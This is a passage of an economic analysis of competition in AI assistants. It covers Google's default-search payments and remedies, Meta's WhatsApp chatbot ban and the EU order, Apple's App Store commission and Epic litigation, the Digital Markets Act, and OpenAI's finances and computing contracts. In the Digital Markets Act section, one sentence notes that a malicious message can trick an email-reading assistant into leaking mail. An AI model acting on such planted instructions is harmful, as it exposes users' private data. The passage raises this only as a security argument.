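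The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing on the search appeal as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so there was no ruling on it by 5 December. They are still arguing before Mehta about how to carry out the remedies, and Google says the enforcers' proposals go beyond what he ordered (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

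Apple is not a defendant in the case, but it has a great deal at stake. If the appeals court orders a ban on the payments, Apple could lose about $20 billion a year of nearly pure profit. If the court overturns the finding, Google could return to long contracts, and Apple would lose its yearly chance to ask for more money.

### Samsung, Gemini and the rival bidders

Google was already paying to place its AI assistant on phones before the judgment. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice-president, had testified about a deal with Samsung that began that January. Google pays Samsung a fixed monthly sum for each device with Gemini preinstalled, plus a share of the Gemini app's advertising revenue. The contract was to run for at least two years, so the companies would have had to replace or shorten it once the one-year limit took effect.

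The fixed sum makes sense for Gemini because AI assistants earn little from advertising so far. A percentage of that revenue would not persuade Samsung to give up a prominent place on its phones, so Google takes the risk that Gemini will not earn back the payment. Samsung gets a percentage in search, where advertising revenue is large and predictable. Under the search agreement of April 2025, Google paid separately for each device and each place where users can search, and the agreement lasted only until the end of September, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*. Google seems to have been adapting its contracts to the 2024 finding before the court ordered it to.

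Fitzgerald also testified that Microsoft and Perplexity, a start-up with an AI search engine, had offered Samsung deals to preinstall their AI apps. The amounts of these offers and of Google's payment are not public, so it is impossible to tell whether Samsung took the highest bid. A Perplexity executive testified in the same hearings that a contract with Google had stopped Motorola from making Perplexity the default assistant on new phones. The final judgment bans that kind of clause.

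These bids show that a phone maker can get companies offering assistants to bid against each other, as the equal-split rule predicts. Google still has an advantage on Android, which it owns, because Samsung needs the Play Store whatever it decides about Gemini. The judgment forbids Google from using the Play Store as a threat, but a phone maker that depends on Google in many other ways may still be reluctant to upset it.

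### A better product or a bought position

Google's defence is that Apple and the others chose the best search engine. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argued on appeal, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The experiment supports much of this defence. Three quarters of desktop users would choose Google even if they knew exactly how good Bing was, and some would be very unhappy to lose Google.

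But Google pays because many users who found Bing on their iPhone would not go back to Google. If nearly all of them would, Google would have no reason to give up 36 percent of the revenue, so quality cannot explain the payment. Users' loyalty also seems to depend only loosely on quality. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, people rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 points, within the margin of error. Google's own tests suggested that it would lose little revenue even if its results were much worse.

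The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, wants the payments banned. When Mehta declined to ban them, its director, Nidhi Hegde, compared the decision to sentencing a bank robber to write a thank-you note for the loot. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also objected, noting that the payments are the conduct at the centre of the case. Douglas Melamed, an antitrust scholar, judged the remedies well fitted to the offence, except for the scope of the ban on Google's illegal conduct (Melamed, 2025, *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*).

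The effect of banning Google's default payments would depend on what Apple did next. If Apple kept Google as the default for nothing, Google would save the $20 billion it pays Apple and its share would not change. If Apple sold the default to Microsoft, Bing would gain many searches, but users who prefer Google and never change their settings would be worse off. Allcott and colleagues put that loss at $73 per user per year on desktop computers. They got a better result by making Bing the default for two weeks and then requiring users to choose, which lowered Google's share by 15 points without hurting users. A payment ban would not produce that arrangement unless a court also ordered it.

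The case for a payment ban is stronger over the long run. Google uses its monopoly profits to pay for default placement, which in turn protects its monopoly. A rival without users cannot earn the money to outbid Google, however good it might become. Mehta accepted the point in part, writing that he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if the other remedies did not restore competition, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

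### Who gains from bidding every year

Suppose the default in Safari is worth $25 billion a year to Google, as it would be if 45 percent of searches left Google when it lost the default. A rival that won the default would get those searches but would probably earn less from each one, because it has fewer advertisers. It could bid no more than it would earn from them. Under the equal-split rule, Apple would then get the rival's highest bid plus half the difference between that bid and Google's $25 billion.

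| Rival's revenue per search, compared with Google's | Rival's highest bid (billions of dollars a year) | Google's payment to Apple | Google's gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival bids | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 |
| 70% | 17.5 | 21.3 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 23.8 | 1.3 |

Google wins in every row because each search is worth more to Google than to its rival. Yearly bidding would therefore mainly move money from Google to Apple and leave Google as the default. The judgment helps Apple by giving rivals a date to prepare for and letting them bid for a small piece they can afford, such as private browsing on the iPad. Access to Google's data and advertisements may also help rivals earn more.

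Google used to pay Apple not to set a different default on other devices or in private browsing, and now it can't. The default is worth less to Google without that restriction, so its payment could fall even with more bidders. If rivals remain as weak as they were in 2024, that drop could outweigh what Apple gains from asking for new bids every year.

Users get little of this money directly. Apple has no particular reason to use it to hold down iPhone prices, since it sets them by what buyers will pay. A rival could pay users instead of paying Apple. In the model, paying users an extra $10 for every two weeks they use Bing would cut Google's share to about 52 percent and leave the average user $107 a year better off. This would cost Microsoft $260 a year for each person who took the money, while Google pays Apple about $10 per device.

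New entrants have a better chance with assistants than with search, because Google has no comparable lead in what it earns from each question. But a one-year default is an expensive way to find customers. Suppose a start-up pays $10 a phone, half of the owners use its assistant, and a third of those keep using it when the default changes, as in the Bing experiment. The start-up then gains one lasting user for every six phones, at a cost of $60. If one lasting user in 20 subscribes at $20 a month, revenue averages $12 a year per lasting user. Answering ten short questions a day for each of them costs about $3 a year at the chip costs estimated earlier. That leaves $9 a year, so the start-up needs almost seven years to recover the $60.

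Google and Microsoft could wait that long. Perplexity could do so only if its investors were patient and accepted that Google could win back the default after 12 months.

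## App platforms that charge or exclude rival assistants: WhatsApp and the App Store

A start-up that cannot outbid Google for default placement can try to reach people inside an app they already use. Until January 2026, WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, was a cheap way to do this. An AI company could open a business account, and people could message its chatbot without installing anything.

### WhatsApp's rule against general-purpose chatbots

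Companies use WhatsApp's Business API to message customers, for example to send boarding passes or answer questions. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms to bar AI providers from using the API if AI was their main product, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. A travel agency could still run a booking chatbot, but Meta AI could remain on WhatsApp while rival general-purpose assistants could not.

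The rule applied to existing chatbots from 15 January 2026, and both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot left WhatsApp. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there, while Microsoft said only that millions had used Copilot. People who had linked a ChatGPT account could keep their conversations. Copilot on WhatsApp had no sign-in, so its users could not transfer their history to Microsoft's app.

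Meta said it had built the interface for businesses to serve their customers, and that chatbots sent far more messages than it had planned for. It may also have wanted those users for Meta AI. By the earlier estimate, a start-up earns about $9 a year from a lasting user after the cost of answering. If Meta expects to earn more than that from the same person using Meta AI, it would make more by excluding the start-up than by charging any fee the start-up could afford.

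### The authorities' orders and Meta's fee

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new rule. Brazil's authority, CADE, issued a similar order in January 2026. Meta exempted phone numbers in both countries from the rule, then switched to paid access in Brazil in March.

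The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its own case in December 2025. The complaints came from the developer of the assistant Poke.com, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival, according to GDN Online. On 4 March 2026, after the Commission had threatened an order, Meta let other assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The fee was about 5 to 13 euro cents a message, depending on the country, according to press reports.

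At those prices, a person who asks ten questions a day would cost the assistant's developer between €179 and €483 a year in fees. The computing for ten short answers a day costs about $3 a year, so the fees were at least 50 times that. No developer could afford to offer a free assistant on those terms, and even a $20 monthly subscription would barely cover the lower figure.

The Commission concluded that the fee was in practice the same as the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Such orders apply before an investigation reaches a verdict, and the only earlier one under the same regulation was against Broadcom in 2019. The new order also covers Italy because the Commission widened its case in April, according to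 PPC Land (2026).

Meta said it would appeal. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company calling the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The complaint is only partly fair. Businesses pay to send some WhatsApp messages, such as advertisements, but service messages, the replies a company sends when a customer writes first, were free under the old terms. A chatbot's answers are service messages, but a popular assistant sends far more of them than a shop does, and Meta has to carry the traffic.

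According to MLex's summary of the full decision, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected the argument that technical strain justified excluding the assistants. A fee close to the cost of carrying the messages would have addressed that strain, and Meta's fee was probably far higher. The Commission also rejected Meta's claim that rivals did not need WhatsApp. That claim is fairly strong for OpenAI, whose users can open the ChatGPT app instead, but much weaker for a small company that few people would look for in an app store.

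As of late 2026, the order is still in force. It lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and breaking it could cost Meta up to 10 percent of its annual revenue. Free access may end with the case, which is still a problem for anyone investing in an assistant that works only on WhatsApp.

### Apple's commission on AI subscriptions

Apple lets rival assistants onto the iPhone and takes a commission on what they sell there. Its App Store keeps 30 percent of a subscription in the first year and 15 percent after that, and most small developers pay 15 percent from the start. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that these commissions brought Apple nearly $900 million from generative AI apps in 2025, about three quarters of it from ChatGPT. At an average rate of 25 percent, people would have spent about $3.6 billion on AI apps through the App Store, equal to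 15 million people paying $20 a month for a year.

The estimated $900 million is close to the $1 billion a year that Apple reportedly pays Google for Gemini, so the rival assistants on the iPhone may be covering most of the cost of the model behind Siri. But it is less than 1 percent of Apple's Services revenue, which includes the App Store, iCloud and Google's search payments, and about a hundredth of Nvidia's gross profit in the October 2026 quarter alone.

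Apple pays no commission on its own assistant. Tim Cook said on the July 2026 earnings call that heavy users of Siri AI would be able to buy a higher iCloud+ plan, according to a transcript published by VectorShift. If that plan cost $20, Apple would keep all of it, while OpenAI keeps $14 of a new $20 subscription sold through the App Store.

### Payment links and the US courts

Developers can avoid the commission by sending users to a website to pay. Apple used to forbid apps from linking to outside payment pages. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued, and in 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to allow the links in the United States. Apple allowed them but charged 12 to 27 percent on purchases made through them (MacRumors, 2026). After paying a card processor as well, developers saved little or nothing, and few used the links.

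In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt and barred it from charging anything on US links. An appeals court upheld most of that ruling in December 2025 but allowed Apple a commission limited to costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to send the customer to the outside page, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

This would base the price on the cost of handing over a customer, rather than on what access to iPhone users is worth to a developer. The resulting fee would probably be a small fraction of Apple's usual commission. Epic Games (2026) told the Supreme Court in August that the lower court had already set a schedule for Apple to justify its proposed fee. Apple asked the Court to halt this work and won only a one-day pause.

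The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027, according to the docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). The justices will decide only whether a court can punish a company for breaking the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct at issue, not what a fair commission is. If Apple wins, the proceedings over the fee become unnecessary, according to MacRumors' *Supreme Court Lets Apple Delay App Store Fee Fight for 24 Hours* (2026), and Apple could try to bring back a charge close to the old one. Microsoft, Spotify and the dating-app company Match Group filed a joint brief in November, presumably on Epic's side, since it came a week after Epic's own.

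### How much this slowed Apple's Services

Growth in Apple's Services revenue slowed from 16 percent in the March quarter of 2026 to 12 percent in the June quarter and 9.8 percent in the September quarter, when revenue reached $31.6 billion (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion*). *Apple's record quarter masks a services slowdown advisors should watch* (Randall, 2026) treated the slowdown as a test of Apple's reputation as a safe investment.

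Changes to the App Store explain only a small part of the slowdown. When an analyst asked about it in July, Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, named exchange rates as the main cause. He also mentioned weaker mobile gaming, the lack of a film to match the previous year's *F1*, changes to the App Store's terms in certain countries, and the US ruling on links. He did not name the countries, but Apple had cut its standard commission in China from 30 to 25 percent in March, and a new law in Japan had made it accept other app stores and payment methods in December 2025.

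Parekh's figures put an upper limit on the damage. Currency accounted for about 2.5 points of the slowdown in growth between the March and June quarters, leaving 1.5 points for everything else. On revenue of about $27.4 billion in the year-earlier quarter, 1.5 points is roughly $0.4 billion a quarter. Gaming and the film account for some of that. The link ruling probably contributed little, because it had already applied for two of the three months in the year-earlier quarter. Currency alone can explain the further slowdown in the September quarter.

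The analyst had also asked whether AI was drawing people's time away from other apps, but Parekh did not answer. If AI is doing so, Apple could lose more from a decline in games, which pay the same commission, than it gains from AI subscriptions.

### Where a $20 subscription goes

To see how the commission affects the developer, suppose an American pays $20 a month for an assistant. The table assumes that a card processor charges about $0.90 on a payment made outside the App Store, and that answering this person's questions costs the developer $4 a month in rented computing. The $4 is an estimate based on Anthropic's accounts. Computing took 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and less than a third of its computing in the first half of the year went to serving customers, so serving them probably costs a little under $4 of every $20 in revenue.

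| How the user pays | Apple | Card processor | Cost of answering | Left for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the app, first year | $6.00 | – | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| In the app, later years | $3.00 | – | $4.00 | $13.00 |
| Through a link, with Apple's old 27% charge | $5.40 | $0.90 | $4.00 | $9.70 |
| On the developer's website, or a US link with no charge | – | $0.90 | $4.00 | $15.10 |

Few developers used the links before 2025 because a new subscriber who paid through a link was worth less to them than one who paid inside the app, as the third row shows.

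The $4 goes on to the cloud company and its suppliers. If the cloud company runs Nvidia's chips and keeps a quarter of the money as its margin, it keeps $1 and spends $3. Chips take up a large share of its costs because they wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings do. If that share is 80 percent, Nvidia receives $2.40. At a gross margin of 72 percent, Nvidia keeps about $1.73 of that, and TSMC, the memory makers and its other suppliers get $0.67. The remaining $0.60 pays for the building and electricity.

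Apple therefore makes more than three times as much as Nvidia from a new subscriber's questions. But the subscription also has to help pay for creating the model. If research and training use twice as much computing as answering questions, as at Anthropic, the computing bill rises to $12 and Nvidia's gross profit to about $5.20. The developer then has $2 a month left for salaries and everything else from a new subscriber who pays in the app, compared with $7.10 from one who pays on the website.

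Nvidia's share is also safer than Apple's. A developer that moves its sales to the web immediately stops paying Apple but still needs just as much computing. Some developers can avoid Nvidia by using TPUs or Trainium, though they still pay another supplier.

### When a developer can avoid the charge

Moving a sale out of the app costs a developer some customers, because people give up when they have to open a browser and type in a card number. It is worth doing only if enough of them finish:

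**share of buyers who must finish on the web = developer's profit in the app ÷ developer's profit on the web**

For a first-year subscriber this is 10 ÷ 15.10, or 66 percent. For one who stays two years, the average in-app profit is $11.50 a month, which raises the share to 76 percent. Apple's cut is therefore hardest to avoid for apps with loyal subscribers, because Apple charges less for subscribers who stay longer.

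By the same calculation, if 80 percent of buyers complete their purchase on the web, the developer earns more from the link only if Apple charges less than 13 percent. A higher fee would work like a ban, sending first-year sales back into the app, where Apple collects 30 percent. Apple therefore has a reason to propose a high fee even if hardly anyone pays it, much as Meta's message fee earned it little but kept rivals away.

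A well-known assistant can avoid the charge without any link. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT on a laptop can sign in on an iPhone, and Apple gets nothing. The commission falls mostly on people who discover an app on their phone and pay there, so it weighs more heavily on new assistants than on ones people use at work. WhatsApp's ban also hurt new assistants more. OpenAI lost a convenient way to reach people, most of whom could still use ChatGPT elsewhere, while an assistant available only through WhatsApp lost its whole business in the countries without an exemption.

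Apple says the commission pays for running the store, checking apps for fraud and malware, and providing developer tools. Those services do cost money, and people may well pay more readily through a company that already has their card details. But a $20 subscription costs Apple no more to process than a $5 one, yet Apple collects four times the commission on it. These reasons support charging some commission, which the appeals court accepted, much better than they support charging 30 percent.

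### The Digital Markets Act and assistants on phones

Access to the phone's own functions is harder to replace than access to an app store or a messaging app. An assistant that can read the user's calendar, see the screen and act inside other apps can do things that a website cannot. The owner of the operating system decides which assistants get this access.

The EU's Digital Markets Act limits that decision. Its main duties took effect in March 2024 and apply to "gatekeepers", companies such as Apple, Google and Meta that run services very many people and businesses depend on. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking a fixed list of duties, without proving harm in each case as it would in an ordinary competition investigation. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for breaking the duty to let developers tell customers about cheaper offers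 elsewhere.

A more important duty for assistants is that a gatekeeper that owns an operating system must give other companies free access to the hardware and software features that its own services use. If Siri AI can search a person's messages and send an email, then OpenAI or Anthropic could demand equivalent access for ChatGPT or Claude. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must give rivals access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

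The law also covers WhatsApp, but the relevant duty is to exchange messages with other messaging services. A chatbot is not clearly a messaging service, which may be why the Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta.

Apple objects on privacy and security grounds that an outside assistant would send people's emails and messages to its developer's computers, outside the protection of Private Cloud Compute. The risk is real, since a malicious message can trick an assistant that reads and acts on email into leaking it. Rivals can reply that people already choose to give outside apps their email, and that Apple could require the same safeguards of everyone. Apple's code for connecting Claude and ChatGPT to Siri somewhat supports the rivals, because it suggests that Apple thinks at least some version of this access can be made safe.

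Apple has avoided giving rivals this access by leaving Siri AI off European iPhones. Rivals don't get the access they wanted because there is no Siri AI feature for them to match. Apple loses less by this than it would if a good assistant decided which phone people buy. A right to equal treatment therefore does little for an assistant developer if the platform owner can withhold the feature from everybody without losing much.

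### xAI's case against Apple and OpenAI

xAI, the developer of the assistant Grok, brought a similar complaint under American antitrust law. In August 2025 it and the social network X sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They alleged that making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone gave OpenAI a flow of questions that rivals could not get, and that Apple also kept Grok down in the App Store's rankings and recommendations. Apple replied that the agreement was not exclusive and that the store treated apps fairly. In the autumn the judge let the case go ahead.

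The first allegation became weaker five months after the suit, when Apple gave Google the larger role in Siri. The deal with OpenAI had not shut out a competitor for long. xAI can still argue that it lost ground in the meantime and that Apple replaced one favoured partner with another.

The ranking complaint does not depend on Siri, and a court would need Apple's internal records to judge it. Apple's motive is less obvious because it earns the same commission on a $20 Grok subscription as on a $20 ChatGPT one. It would lose money by hiding Grok unless the users who didn't find it subscribed to something else in the store.

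## OpenAI: a model developer seeking its own users, devices and chips

OpenAI is under pressure from both its computing suppliers and phone makers. It buys its computing from cloud companies and chip makers, and it reaches many of its users on phones whose makers take a commission or, as Apple now does with Siri, favour an assistant built on another company's models. To depend less on both groups, OpenAI has built a huge audience of its own, started work on a device, signed contracts with almost every large supplier of computing and begun designing a chip. This has been very expensive so far, and in the third quarter of 2026 the company lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in.

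### Revenue and the cost of answering

OpenAI is private, so most of its figures become public through leaks. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on a person familiar with what the company told investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, also reports the losses, which the Wall Street Journal took from company documents. The first-quarter figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*.

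| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue (billions of dollars) | Adjusted operating loss (billions of dollars) | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | about 7.0 | $1.22 |
| Second | 6.7 | 10.1 | $1.50 |
| Third | 10.0 | 10.9 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay. Including that pay, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion, according to the Financial Times. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter and a far smaller loss, though the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

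Growth then stopped, at least for a while. The Wall Street Journal reported that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had expected (cited in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Annualised revenue is a loose measure because OpenAI adds its income from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). OpenAI stressed in a statement that annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

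OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. To reach the 2027 figure, it would have to bring in revenue at more than twice its current rate, on average, over that year.

OpenAI has underestimated its spending. In early 2025 it expected to burn $8 billion of cash in 2026. It raised the forecast to $17 billion later that year and to $25 billion in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. By December the forecast was $45 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so it would have to average nearly $14 billion in each of the other three to reach the forecast.

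How much of this goes on answering questions depends on whose questions count. Published margins for OpenAI range from 33 to 70 percent.

| Measure | Margin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts, 2025 | 43% | Revenue of $13.07 billion less the $7.5 billion that OpenAI booked as cost of revenue |
| Adjusted gross margin, 2025 (press report) | 33% | Probably the computing for free users as well |
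| Gross margin, first quarter of 2026 (press report) | 39% | Probably the same |
| "Compute margin", October 2025 (press report) | 70% | Computing for paying users only |

The audited figures come from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the newer gross margin from The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, and the compute margin from PYMNTS's *OpenAI 'Compute Margin' Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* separately calculated a margin of about 30 percent by comparing $4 billion of inference costs with $6 billion of revenue during GPT-5's time as OpenAI's main model.

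The difference between 33 and 70 percent is mostly the cost of serving free users, which can be roughly estimated. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts the cost of inference at $8.4 billion in 2025. The compute margin rose from 52 to 70 percent that year, so computing for paying users probably cost about 38 percent of revenue, or $5 billion. That leaves $3.4 billion for free users. If 570 million of them used ChatGPT in an average week, each cost about $6 a year.

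Sacra projects that OpenAI will spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026. With the $30 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected early in the year, that would leave a margin of 53 percent, well above the 39 percent it had in the first quarter.

### How ChatGPT found an audience without a phone

That money has bought OpenAI an audience that few companies can match. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). It reached the first billion in the middle of 2026, seven months after OpenAI's target, and The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) called the delay the first real sign that the company could miss its own forecasts.

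When OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free website in November 2022, no phone, browser or search engine came with anything similar, so ChatGPT had no default to displace, and Google and Apple had no placement to defend or sell. Phone apps followed in 2023, and people downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times between October 2024 and September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. This fits Thompson's argument that the internet lets a company deal directly with millions of customers at little cost. Apple could charge for subscriptions sold inside the app, but not for people's regular use of it.

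The habit is probably worth a good deal. In the search experiment described earlier, the researchers estimated that a third of users never reconsider their search engine. Most people's first AI assistant was ChatGPT.

Finding users has become expensive for OpenAI, which spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, 44 percent of its revenue. Part of that paid for selling to businesses, and part may have paid for free users' computing, since $527 million of it went to Microsoft.

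Weekly users are also a generous measure of use, because someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who works in ChatGPT all day. Epoch AI notes that visits to ChatGPT's website grew only 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while weekly users grew about threefold. The simplest explanation is that people moved to the phone app, which those traffic counts miss. It's also possible that newer users ask fewer questions.

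### Copilot, Gemini and Meta AI

Building an AI assistant into products people already use has not been enough to win the market. Microsoft put Copilot into Windows, Office and the Edge browser. Google put Gemini into Android, Chrome and Gmail, and Meta added Meta AI to WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook.

| Assistant | Comes with | Users, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nothing of OpenAI's own | 1.2 billion a week (November 2026) |
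| Gemini | Android, Chrome, Google's apps | 1 billion a month (October 2026) |
| Meta AI | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook | 1 billion a month (May 2025) |
| Copilot, all versions | Windows, Edge, Office | 150 million a month (October 2025) |

Monthly counts are higher than weekly ones because they include people who use a product only occasionally. If 60 percent of Gemini's monthly users open it in a given week, its weekly audience is about half the size of ChatGPT's.

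Copilot is the clearest test of the value of distribution, because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models and built Copilot largely on them. For years people could get much the same model from a button on their computer or by going to ChatGPT, and far more of them went to ChatGPT. Microsoft also struggled to find buyers. In January 2026 it had sold 15 million seats of its paid Copilot for Office, about 3 percent of its more than 450 million business subscriptions to Office. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* reported that more than 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid around the same time, though the comparison is unfair to Microsoft, which charged about $30 a month and usually needed an employer's approval.

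Copilot has had limited success partly because Microsoft has no phone operating system, and because an assistant on an office computer competes for only a few hours of the working day.

Google has the phones, and Gemini has done much better. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports Alphabet's count for October, which was 54 percent higher than a year earlier. Over about the same period, ChatGPT grew by 50 percent, from 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion, and added more people than Gemini. Placement explains only part of Gemini's growth. Google reported 450 million monthly users in July 2025 and 650 million that October, after releasing an image editor that became very popular. Gemini's place on Android phones had hardly changed in those three months. Placement seems to have mattered much more once people had a reason to open the app.

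Meta AI's billion monthly users are harder to judge against ChatGPT's because Meta put the assistant in the search bars of apps with more than 3 billion daily users, where people can use it almost by accident. Meta also barred rival chatbots from WhatsApp, which suggests that it did not think the search bar was enough.

Copilot had distribution and still lost, so distribution alone did not decide the outcome. But OpenAI also had more than a year when no phone came with a comparable assistant. A start-up that launched an equally good product today would have to compete with Gemini or Siri already on the phone and with people's habit of using ChatGPT. Gemini's performance over the last year suggests that a good assistant with default placement can keep pace even with the market leader.

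### Advertising and apps inside ChatGPT

Most of the 1.2 billion users pay nothing, so in early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States, on the free version and the cheaper Go subscription. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer, according to The Keyword's *ChatGPT hits 900 million weekly active users*. By August, they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief as saying the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last.

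Google's search revenue suggests how much ChatGPT's revenue could grow. Fry said that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google, but OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Google's search business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), or $253 billion at an annual rate. At that rate, Google would earn about $51 billion a year from as many questions as ChatGPT handles. ChatGPT's $2 billion to $3 billion is 4 to 6 percent of that.

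The advertisements bring in between $1.75 and $2.60 a person each year, averaged over all free users. That covers less than half the cost of answering each person's questions, based on the 2025 estimate of $6. The gap with Google should narrow as OpenAI signs up more advertisers and shows advertisements in more countries. It probably won't close, because many questions people ask ChatGPT, such as how to word an email to a landlord, don't relate to anything an advertiser could sell.

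Apple takes up to 30 percent of a subscription sold in an iPhone app but nothing from an ordinary advertisement, which gives advertising an advantage over subscriptions. Apple also takes nothing when people use an app to buy physical goods or book a hotel, so OpenAI has a reason to turn ChatGPT into a place to shop.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to other companies' apps in October 2025, starting with a small group that included Booking.com, Spotify, Canva and Zillow. A user can ask for a two-bedroom flat and see Zillow's listings inside the conversation. In Thompson's terms, OpenAI would like to be the aggregator, with these companies as interchangeable suppliers. The companies have resisted that role, or at least have not needed to accept it. OpenAI also introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT and charged sellers a fee on each purchase, but scaled it back in March 2026 so that shops could use their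 own. The shops kept the payment and the customer's details, and OpenAI has to earn its share mainly by selling them advertisements.

### The device with Jony Ive

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, for about $6.5 billion in shares. The first device could ship in spring 2027, according to the early-2026 report in The Decoder, and the products in development include a smart speaker.

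A device of its own would give OpenAI the default placement it now lacks and let it decide how much access ChatGPT has to the microphone and the user's data. But a speaker wouldn't replace the phone, which holds the user's messages, photographs and calendar, and Apple and Google would still decide what ChatGPT can access there.

OpenAI expects hardware to be a small part of its revenue. It forecasts $1.5 billion from devices and other new products in 2027 and $15 billion, about 5 percent of its total revenue, in 2030. If all of the 2027 revenue came from a $300 device, OpenAI would sell 5 million of them, enough for fewer than one in 200 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

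The timing is also poor, because a newcomer has to buy memory from the same three makers that have been raising Apple's costs, without Apple's orders or its stock of older chips. People have also been slow to buy AI gadgets. The start-up Humane stopped selling its AI Pin, a small device worn on clothing, ten months after the first deliveries in 2024. OpenAI has a far better-known assistant than Humane did, which improves its chances, but a device that people carry in addition to a phone has to do something the phone can't.

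### Spreading the computing contracts

OpenAI's bargaining position was weakest with Microsoft. It paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, more than its entire revenue of $13.07 billion. About $10.6 billion of this was for research and $6 billion for serving customers, some of which was probably Microsoft's share of revenue. A developer that depends so heavily on one cloud company has few good alternatives, and OpenAI has been securing more since then. The table gives the terms of its deals as the companies announced them or the press first reported them.

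| Supplier | Terms | What changed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | October 2025: a further $250 billion of cloud services | Microsoft gave up its right to be offered new computing contracts first |
| Oracle | 2025: about $300 billion over five years | Oracle builds the data centres, largely with borrowed money |
| Amazon | November 2025 and February 2026: $138 billion over several years, including 2 gigawatts of Trainium | A second large cloud, with chips that are not Nvidia's |
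| AMD | October 2025: 6 gigawatts of accelerators | OpenAI can earn up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Broadcom | October 2025: 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs | OpenAI takes on the risk that the design disappoints |
| Cerebras | January 2026: 750 megawatts by 2028, for more than $10 billion | Faster answers, from a supplier that needs OpenAI more than OpenAI needs it |

Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. That averages $150 billion a year over five years, three times its present revenue.

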